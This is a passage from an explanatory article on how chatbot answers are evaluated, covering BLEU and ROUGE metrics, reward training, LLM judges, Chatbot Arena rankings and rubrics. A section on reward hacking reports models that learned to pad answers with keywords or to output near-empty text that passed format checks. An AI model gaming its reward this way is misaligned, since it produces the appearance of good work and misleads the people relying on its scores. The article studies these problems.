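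Tests are even less informative about refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found that models would pass 60% to 80% of refactoring tasks if only the tests counted. The pass rate on written criteria, such as whether the model had removed the old code, was roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

### Coding help that is not a program

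People also ask chatbots why a program is slow, whether a patch is safe to accept, or whether to remove duplicates in the program or in the database. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which developers named searching for answers as their most common use of AI. The answers to such questions are prose, so string matching has the same problems here.

Mohammed and colleagues turned comments on proposed code changes into 15 questions. One is whether two ways of looking up a value in a table differ in a particular piece of code. They differ only if the value is missing, so a good answer can start with "Yes" and explain what happens when the value is missing, or with "No" and explain that there is no difference when it is present.

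Comparing responses with a stored answer doesn't work here, so the researchers wrote detailed criteria for each question, which took an average of 12 hours of work. They also ran short programs to confirm the facts. Running a program can show that a claim about the code is true, but not that the explanation is clear or includes what the user needs to know.

SWE Atlas has 124 questions about large software projects. A language model checks each answer against about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 40.8% of the time. One question is why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 ran the service and reproduced the fault, but it failed because it hadn't tested an address that matched no contact. Its answer might still have satisfied someone who only wanted to know the cause.

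Several 2026 benchmarks cover whole coding conversations, with a language model playing the developer. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) runs tests to decide whether the agent solved the task. *SWE-Journey* (2026) has hidden tests for each step, but some simulated developers accept the assistant's claim that a step is finished without checking. *UserSWE* (2026) runs tests after every turn. One model then writes a verdict based on the results, and a model from another family must approve it. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) measures progress with 6 to 18 weighted yes-or-no criteria per task.

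*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) starts from real conversations, in which the developer's first message rarely specifies the whole task. It combines the requirements from all the messages into one complete description and the agent then works alone, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would have asked the right questions. It scores code quality as well as test results.

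These benchmarks mostly score the code that the conversation produces, so an assistant that explains its changes clearly could get the same score as one that leaves the developer confused if both write the same program.

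## When string matching agrees with human preferences

On ordinary chatbot requests, string matching can match human preferences much better than studies of long answers suggest. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict which of two responses a person had preferred. BLEU did almost as well as reward models, which developers train for this purpose on large collections of human choices.

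### Predicting votes in Chatbot Arena

The human choices came from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site picks the models and reveals their names only after the visitor votes, so a model's reputation can't sway the choice.

Chang and colleagues took a public collection of 33,000 comparisons, removed ties and very short or very long prompts and responses, and drew 900 of the remaining comparisons at random. Nine language models then wrote a reference answer to each prompt. Some models refused a few prompts, which left 889 comparisons. For each pair, the response with the higher BLEU score counted as the predicted winner.

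| Rule for picking the winner | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

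The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in the section on the experiment, so BLEU trails by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. If the two methods picked different winners in 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.3/889), or about 1.8 points. A gap of 1.4 points could then easily be due to chance, while a gap of 3.4 would be borderline statistically significant.

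The length baseline, which always picks the longer response, matches human preferences 65.1% of the time, so a metric that reached 65% on these pairs might be measuring only length. BLEU with five references beats the baseline by nine percentage points, far more than sampling error would explain.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore, each with a single Claude reference, did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score (after putting both on the same scale) did better than either alone, which suggests that their errors differ somewhat.

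### What the references have to be like

BLEU did worse than the length baseline when its references came from the weakest model, so most of its success depends on having a good reference answer. Adding four more references to a good one gained only about two points.

String matching also tended to agree less with human preferences when the references were much longer than the responses, with a correlation of −0.78 between length mismatch and human agreement across the reference writers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the group, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful ones.

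BLEU's brevity penalty, exp(1 − *r*/*c*), is another possible explanation. Suppose two responses have the same n-gram precision, but one has average length and the other is 20% longer. With a Claude reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.72, so the longer response scores about 30% higher. With a Gemini reference, the factors are 0.03 and 0.06, and the longer response scores more than twice as high. The longer the reference, the more BLEU behaves like the length baseline. Using several references would reduce this problem, because the penalty uses the reference closest in length to the response.

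Chang and colleagues also compared results by subject, using 18,219 Arena votes and one Claude reference per prompt. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. An Arena vote records which answer a visitor liked, and the visitor may not have run the program, so the good result on code is consistent with the evidence that BLEU can't distinguish working programs from broken ones.

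### Why the same method fails on other long answers

The agreement may be high partly because many of the pairs were easy. Chang and colleagues had removed the ties, and the collection dates from 2023, when the chatbots on the site differed greatly in quality. Such pairs are easier for other metrics too, as GPT-4's results as a judge showed. Gehrmann (2025) describes the same pattern for translations in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Language models were almost perfect at picking the better of two translations when human ratings were far apart, but when the ratings were close, GPT-4o was right only 61% to 80% of the time, depending on the languages.

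A metric could do well on the Arena pairs and still hardly separate the similar models that Krishnappa and colleagues tested on Reddit questions. The study doesn't break down agreement by how far apart the responses were, but suppose one response was clearly better in 40% of the pairs and BLEU got 95% of those right. It would then need only about 60% on the rest to reach 74.2% overall.

A second reason is that comparing two answers to the same prompt is easier than scoring answers to different prompts. Some prompts produce low BLEU scores for every answer, for example because the reference is unusually worded. Suppose a score's variance includes 1 unit from the answer's quality, 4 from the prompt and 2 from random error, with no other sources. The score's correlation with quality across answers to different prompts is then √(1/7), or 0.38.

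When both answers respond to the same prompt, its effect cancels out. The difference in quality has a variance of 2 and the difference in error a variance of 4, so the correlation between the two differences is √(2/6), or 0.58. If everything is normally distributed, the metric picks the better answer with probability

½ + arcsin(0.58)/π ≈ 0.70

A correlation that looks poor can therefore occur alongside 70% agreement with human preferences. This may partly explain the contrast with the dialogue studies, which correlated scores across many conversations.

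Comparing responses to the same instruction can't fully explain why string matching sometimes agrees with human preferences. Skopek and colleagues also made that kind of comparison, and with one set of references ROUGE did little better than guessing. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, people clearly preferred the human-written explanations, but the system's answers scored higher on ROUGE-L.

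Another explanation from Chang and colleagues is that a strong reference contains the right facts in the right format. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether some financial advice is fraudulent and requires the answer as a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read. Both responses call the promised 200% return suspicious, but the one that uses JSON scores 8.7 out of 100, while the other scores 2.7.

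The poor results with weak references fit this explanation but don't prove it, since strong and weak models also differ in style and length. The results by subject fit less well, because facts matter a great deal in maths, where BLEU did badly, and much less in creative writing and role play, which made up a large part of the writing category. A direct test would be to change one fact in each reference and leave the other words alone. The near-copy of the router advice, which scored well despite the wrong waiting time, suggests that BLEU scores would hardly change.

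Model-written references may also help because chatbots tend to give similar answers, as they did when most of them compared time to a river. A strong chatbot's reference is likely to share the content and layout of other good chatbot answers, whereas a Reddit user might make a different point. If so, BLEU partly measures resemblance to a strong chatbot and would undervalue a good answer that took an unusual approach. Nobody has tested this on the Arena votes.

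### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues went on to train models with BLEU as the reward. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and a program scores them against a reference. The training method, GRPO, then converts each score *r* into an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses to the same prompt have BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A BLEU score of 0.15 is low, but training uses only how it compares with the other responses' scores, and BLEU had done well at that kind of comparison.

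The researchers started with 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written a little under half of them. After training, GPT-4.1 mini judged the models on MT-Bench, WildBench and both versions of Arena-Hard. The table shows the average score across the four tests, on a scale of 0 to 100.

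| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the smaller reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

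Using BLEU as the reward produced 89% of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model. Random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU must have supplied useful information.

However, imitating the references for the same number of steps worked better than GRPO training with BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Much of the benefit seems to come from the references, and BLEU is only one way to use them. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison of the two methods is entirely fair, since a GRPO step and an imitation step do different things.

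Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model, with one response in each pair from the version trained with BLEU and the other from the version trained with the reward model. They had not seen any outputs before and didn't know which model had written which response. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%.

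These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second rater preferred the reward model's response outright in 47.5% of pairs, so if that rater called more than 5% of pairs a tie, the reward model won more often than BLEU did. The raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both picked a winner. The result rules out a severe failure, such as fluent-looking nonsense that happens to match n-grams, but it is too imprecise to show that the two models are equally good.

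An automatic fact-checker gave the BLEU-trained model more favourable results. It searched the web for evidence on each claim, then combined the share of claims that were supported with a measure of whether the response had enough supported claims. The BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 on one set of long factual questions and 54.2 on questions about history, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the reward-model version. The two were level on a set of shorter questions. The checker doesn't test whether a response answers the question, and the two longer sets had only 100 questions each.

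The choice of prompts and references made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest, slightly below its starting score. With references by Gemini, it scored only 34.6 even after training on the hardest prompts. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, which may have made the reward depend more on length than on content.

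### Later tests

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BLEU independently as a reward for the two Qwen models. They used 10,000 prompts, reference answers from GPT-4o mini and five instruction-following tests.

| Average over five tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 |
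| Imitating the same references | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |

Training with BLEU again improved the models a great deal, but clearly less than training with the reward model or by imitation. Part of the gap is probably because Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues gained a lot by choosing hard ones. Jiang and colleagues were also promoting their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for BLEU.

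The method is itself a kind of string matching. A language model picks keywords from the reference, about 15% of its words, and the reward depends on how many of them appear in the response in the same order. Small programs also check the response's length and formatting. This raised the averages to 39.8 and 31.1, higher than those from the reward model. Matching a few important words seems to work better than matching all of them.

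String matching can also improve a model that has already learned to imitate the references. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the researchers used ROUGE to pick the best and worst responses and trained the model to favour the best. This raised one model's Arena-Hard score from 42.2 to 52.1 and the other's from 56.5 to 67.4. Using a reward model to pick the responses raised the scores to 58.6 and 72.2, and using a judge that could see the reference worked about as well as the reward model or slightly better. On AlpacaEval, ROUGE added only two or three points, while the reward model added 18 to 20.

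In another experiment, string matching made models worse. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE-L as the reward to train two small Qwen models that could already follow instructions. GPT-4's average rating of their answers fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5 for the larger model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the smaller one. The references were Reddit answers, responses by an older OpenAI model, and web documents. Many of these were probably worse than what the models could write before the training.

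But the references contained useful information that ROUGE-L failed to extract. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on human and other quality ratings to score responses by comparing them with the same references. Using its scores as the reward raised the averages to 3.98 and 3.74.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, trained models that had little or no ability to follow instructions. Such a model may answer a request with irrelevant text, so almost any resemblance to a good answer is an improvement. A competent assistant gains less from copying a reference's wording and can lose more. This difference would explain the conflicting results, but that is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their metrics, prompts and references.

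Researchers still use string matching as a reward. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) combines word-overlap F1 and ROUGE-L to train models on poetry and meeting summaries. *REVA-PO* (2026) uses BLEU for chest X-ray reports, where the image determines most of the content. Before training, BLEU and a measure of clinical accuracy agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average, and training on BLEU also improved clinical accuracy.

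### Can a model game the reward?

A model is reward hacking when it learns to raise its reward without improving its answers. Gehrmann recounts that earlier systems trained on word-overlap scores did this by producing relevant words in sentences that didn't read properly. Researchers partly fixed the problem by mixing in ordinary imitation training or adding further rewards.

Recent models still exploit simple matching rules. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their ordered keyword score with the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the model learned to write extremely long answers that covered more keywords, and the smaller Qwen model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that had to name the emotions in a video listed many emotional words to improve its chance of a match, until the researchers added a penalty for length.

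Rules that ignore the question are even easier to exploit. *LIFT* (2026) describes training a model with a checker that tests only whether a response obeys formal constraints, such as including nested quotation marks. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18, and some outputs that got full marks were little more than punctuation and numbers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that publicly released models trained this way followed constraints better but gave worse answers.

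BLEU is harder to game than these rules, because padding, very short answers and repeated phrases don't raise the score. Chang and colleagues found no obvious hacking. Their BLEU-trained Qwen models began many responses with "Certainly!" (more than half for the smaller model), but under 1% of the references contained that phrase, so it added almost nothing to their scores. However, each model trained on only 5,000 prompts for a single pass, and the researchers did not study longer training, which would give a model more time to learn to exploit the metric.

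## Comparing answers by judgement, with and without a reference

Someone who reads two answers to the wifi question can pick the better one without a reference answer. Pairwise comparison turns many such choices into a ranking of chatbots. The judge can be a person or a language model, and a language model can judge with or without a reference answer.

### What the judge sees and returns

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge responses to their own prompts (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025), whereas paid raters usually get other people's prompts and written guidelines. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses across 11 kinds of task. Their raters spent about three minutes on each pair and called about 5% of the pairs ties.

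An LLM judge gets the same material as text. The typical prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) contains the user's question, both responses, and instructions for the judge. The instructions are to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the responses, though judges often fail to ignore them. The judge writes a short explanation and then a letter for the winner or for a tie.

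A judge can instead score each response separately, but direct comparison seems to work better. Shi and colleagues tested 11 judge models with basic prompts. When the models compared two responses directly, they picked the one people preferred 72.3% of the time. When they scored each response from 1 to 5, they gave the preferred one the higher score 67.8% of the time.

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena made judgement the standard method in 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as people agreed with each other. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and a chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Chatbot Arena uses human votes. Arena-Hard, released in 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

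### From votes to a ranking

A chatbot's win rate depends on its opponents, so winning 60% of comparisons against weak models can be a worse result than winning 50% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that also ranks athletes and video game players, allows for this. It gives each chatbot a rating and predicts every vote from the difference between two ratings. If *D* is A's rating minus B's, then

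P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.56), so A should win about 64% of comparisons. With a lead of 10 points, A should win only 51.4%. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that wins 60% of comparisons against opponents rated 1,000 gets a rating of about 1,070, which is lower than the 1,200 for a model that wins 50% against opponents rated 1,200.

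Two models can be rated on the same scale without being compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, for example if A writes the best code and C the best stories. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method also assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons links every pair of models.

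If the opponents' ratings are known, the standard error of a model's rating after *n* votes is roughly

SE = 174 / √(*n* *p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is its win rate and 174 is 400 divided by ln 10. With 3,000 votes and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.3 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### Order, length, style and familiar text

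LLM judges can favour a response because of its position. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 24%, and it usually picked whichever answer came first. Shi and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and average the two accuracies, so a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%.

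Judges can also mistake length for quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, while GPT-4 did so twice.

People don't always prefer the longer response. In the BLEU study by Chang and colleagues, always picking the longer response predicted 65% of the Arena votes. Lyu and colleagues balanced their pairs so that half the responses were longer than the baseline model's and half were shorter. With this balance, picking the longer response matched people's choice 43.1% of the time, and picking the shorter one matched it 53.2% of the time. On questions about a supplied text, picking the longer response matched people's choice only 28.3% of the time.

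Lyu and colleagues measure length bias as the share of pairs in which a judge picks the longer response minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. Their best judge, Llama-3.1-70B with a human-written reference, had a bias of only 1.4 points. But on the same pairs, people chose the shorter response about 10 points more often than the longer one, so even this judge was probably biased towards longer responses compared with people.

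Judges also tend to favour text like their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which judges recognised and preferred their own responses, and later work that linked this preference to the text's familiarity. All the judges Lyu and colleagues tested strongly preferred model-written responses to human-written ones. The researchers suspect the judges favoured the style of the model-written responses, though these may sometimes have been better. AlpacaEval 2.0 is particularly exposed to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline model.

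Style can sway human voters too. Surge AI, which sells human data labelling and so has an interest in the matter, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors reward bold text, lists and emojis over correct answers. Some disagreement is normal, since the judges in the study by Zheng and colleagues disagreed on 37% of pairs when ties counted. Surge AI's figure is higher, but people who check the facts carefully apply a different standard from visitors who vote for the answer they like.

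### Correcting for length and style

Evaluators can estimate how much length and formatting affect the votes and subtract that effect. Chatbot Arena does this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*D* + *cx*)/400))

Here *x* is the difference in style between the two responses, such as how much longer A's response is, and *c* is the effect of one unit of that difference in rating points. The program estimates *c* and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to a 100-point lead, and its extra length accounts for 60 of those points. A's corrected lead is then 40 points, and it should win about 56% of comparisons between equally long responses. The Arena's version also counts headings, lists and bold text.

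AlpacaEval has used a similar correction since 2024. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested it by asking one GPT-4 model for shorter or longer answers. The model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it.

The correction can also remove a real advantage. If one chatbot's wifi answers are longer because they include two more useful checks, the correction attributes some of the credit for those checks to length. The corrected and uncorrected scores are worth reading together, because a large gap between them means the ranking depends heavily on how the answers look.

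### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues analysed records of about two million Arena comparisons. Their main complaint is that a company could test many versions of a model privately, publish the best one and withhold the other scores. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site between January and March 2025, shortly before the company launched Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then released a model that ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with companies such as Meta and has its own models on the site.

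As a test, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the site is now called, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable.

But choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an advantage. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of about 11 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. More votes per model would reduce the error. Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says fresh votes after release reduce it towards zero.

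Singh and colleagues had given a much larger estimate of about 100 points for ten variants, though their paper also gives about 50 points for twenty. Both numbers come from simulations, and Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The objection is fair, but real variants do differ in quality. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly too large to be explained by chance alone.

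Fresh votes won't remove that kind of advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are finding the model that suits Arena visitors, which may not be the best one for anyone else. Willison criticised an earlier reply by the site for avoiding what he saw as the main point, that companies have an incentive to game the ranking because they can hide weak scores.

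The researchers also found that companies receive very different amounts of data from the site. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. More appearances give a company more prompts to learn from. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so this doesn't show how much the model would have gained in human votes.

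One factual dispute is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues' final figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data and code may not be public. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. They recommend publishing every score, limiting private tests to perhaps three variants at a time, and using the same rules to remove open and closed models. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000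 fresh votes. It did not agree to publish the scores of unreleased models.

In August 2026 Arena's website still carried this reply, which describes the changes as plans, so it is unclear how far the site has changed its practice. Its ranking is still a useful record of which answers visitors prefer when they don't know which chatbot wrote them. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, and leads of 10 or 20 points deserve little weight.

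### Giving the judge a reference

An LLM judge can miss an error if it doesn't know the right answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade maths answers, it made 14 mistakes in 20 gradings without a reference and 3 with one. Shi and colleagues tested whether references also help on more open-ended requests. They used five datasets in which people had chosen between two responses, and GPT-4o wrote a reference for each prompt. The table shows how often the judges picked the same response as people did. The last column shows GPT-4o judging with its own references.

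| Instructions to the judge | 11 open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Older prompt with a reference added | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Pick the response more similar to the reference | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Reference with detailed instructions on using it | 79.1% | 87.6% |

The instructions in the prompt mattered a lot for the open models. The most successful prompt describes the reference as an example of a good response and instructs the judge to check facts against it. An older prompt that included the same references but gave less guidance on how to use them improved on the basic prompt by less than two points.

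Weak judges gained the most. With the best prompt, Mistral-7B rose from 47.0% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than a point overall, probably because a reference it wrote itself added little new information. Better references helped it more. On a dataset of deliberately misleading responses, its accuracy was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own, and 88.4% after people had corrected some of the references.

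References also raised average agreement between the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because judges can make the same mistakes. In tests on health answers, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three LLM judges repeated another model's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

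Lyu and colleagues had already tested human-written references, which the raters who chose between the responses never saw. The table shows the results for the best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, on some of the 11 tasks. Random guessing scored about 48% because ties were allowed.

| Agreement with people | Judge alone | With a human reference | ROUGE | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 71.9% |
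| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| Writing new text | 64.1% | 70.3% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| All 11 tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% | 60.3% | 67.0% |

The reference helped most on questions about a supplied text and may have hurt on brainstorming. If each task had about 160 pairs, a three-point fall could easily be chance, but an eight-point rise would be harder to explain that way. The gain on writing new text is surprising because that task includes requests such as a poem about tacos, for which two good responses may have almost nothing in common.

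Human references helped LLM judges more than references by GPT-4 Turbo did. ROUGE and embedding similarity benefited more from the GPT-4 Turbo references. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to style, because different models' responses tend to have similar wording. An LLM judge can use the content of a human reference even when the style differs.

### When a reference punishes good answers

Shi and colleagues' best prompt tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Suppose the reference for the wifi question says to restart the router. One response repeats this advice, and another also asks whether other devices lose the connection. The second response might lose because of that question, even though the answer would reveal the cause. The results for GPT-4o suggest that this risk is real, since it was less accurate when told to pick the response more similar to the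 reference than when given no reference.

The opposite instruction also has a drawback. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) tells its judge, which scores answers to questions about company filings, to penalise contradictions of the reference but not extra information. The judge then doesn't mark down useful additions, but it can also miss invented figures that the reference doesn't mention.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how a reference affects a judge looking for factual errors in news summaries. The same judge checked sentences that people had already labelled correct or wrong. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences it flagged and the share of correct ones it left alone, so guessing gives 50%.

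| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| A reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Adding a correct reference undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because the reference left those facts out. The judge may also have relied on comparing the two short summaries because that is easier than finding a fact in an article. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps if it is the only acceptable answer and harms if it is one of many.

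That rule may be too simple. It rests on one judge and one collection of summaries, and Lyu and colleagues found gains on writing tasks with many acceptable answers. The tasks also differed, and an example of good writing may help a judge choose the better of two texts even if it misleads a judge looking for unsupported facts.

A judge with a reference can be too strict even on factual questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on legal questions that had official answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

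An evaluator can test for such problems before trusting the scores. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives three judges from different developers the case, a reference solution and the essay, and takes the median of their grades. The judges also grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If the last two got high grades, the judges would be rewarding legal language or length. A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference would be another useful control, for the wifi question as well.

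### Questions the judge cannot answer

References matter most when the judge can't answer the question correctly. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) compared judges' verdicts with expert labels on answers to business and finance questions, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in another company differ. Without a reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Providing a correct reference written by a person largely solved this problem.

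The judge also has to grade by the reference it is given, even when it would answer differently. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the correct references to 49.8% with the wrong ones, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but that of its reasoning version fell only to 85.2%.

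Rejecting an absurd reference could protect a test from errors in its answer key, but it does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, for instance because a fact changed after the judge's training. Lee and colleagues found that the problem nearly disappeared when the replacement reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, which suggests that the judges could do the task but gave that knowledge more weight than the reference.

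For some questions, such as whether a plan for AI safety research is promising, nobody could write a reference answer with confidence. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) examines whether models can judge such proposals, and *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' taste in experimental research against that of human experts. The only standard in such cases is what experts prefer, so a test needs many of their verdicts. With 100 pairs of proposals, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and a judge that agreed with the experts 60% of the time would be barely distinguishable from one that guessed.

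Evaluators can use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of LLM judgements, but this reduces human labelling only to a limited extent when the judge is weak. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half compared with using human labels alone.

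## Grading against written criteria

A rubric lists what any good response must contain or avoid, so two responses that share hardly any words can both earn full marks. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing a restaurant for a Tuesday dinner in New York with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, but each must be in New York, open on Tuesday night and able to serve a vegan.

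### A rubric for the memo summary

Somebody first writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a number of points, with negative points for things to avoid. A grader then decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points:

score = points earned / total of all positive points

Suppose the one-page memo from the earlier example announces an office move. A rubric for summarising it could look like this:

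| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the office is moving to Mill Street | +5 |
| Gives the date of the move, 3 March | +5 |
| Gives the deadline for packing, 28 February | +6 |
| Warns that the new building has no parking | +4 |
| Makes a claim that the memo does not support | −8 |

Here are two good summaries and a bad one:

- A: "The office moves to Mill Street on 3 March. Staff must pack their desks by 28 February. The new building has no car park."
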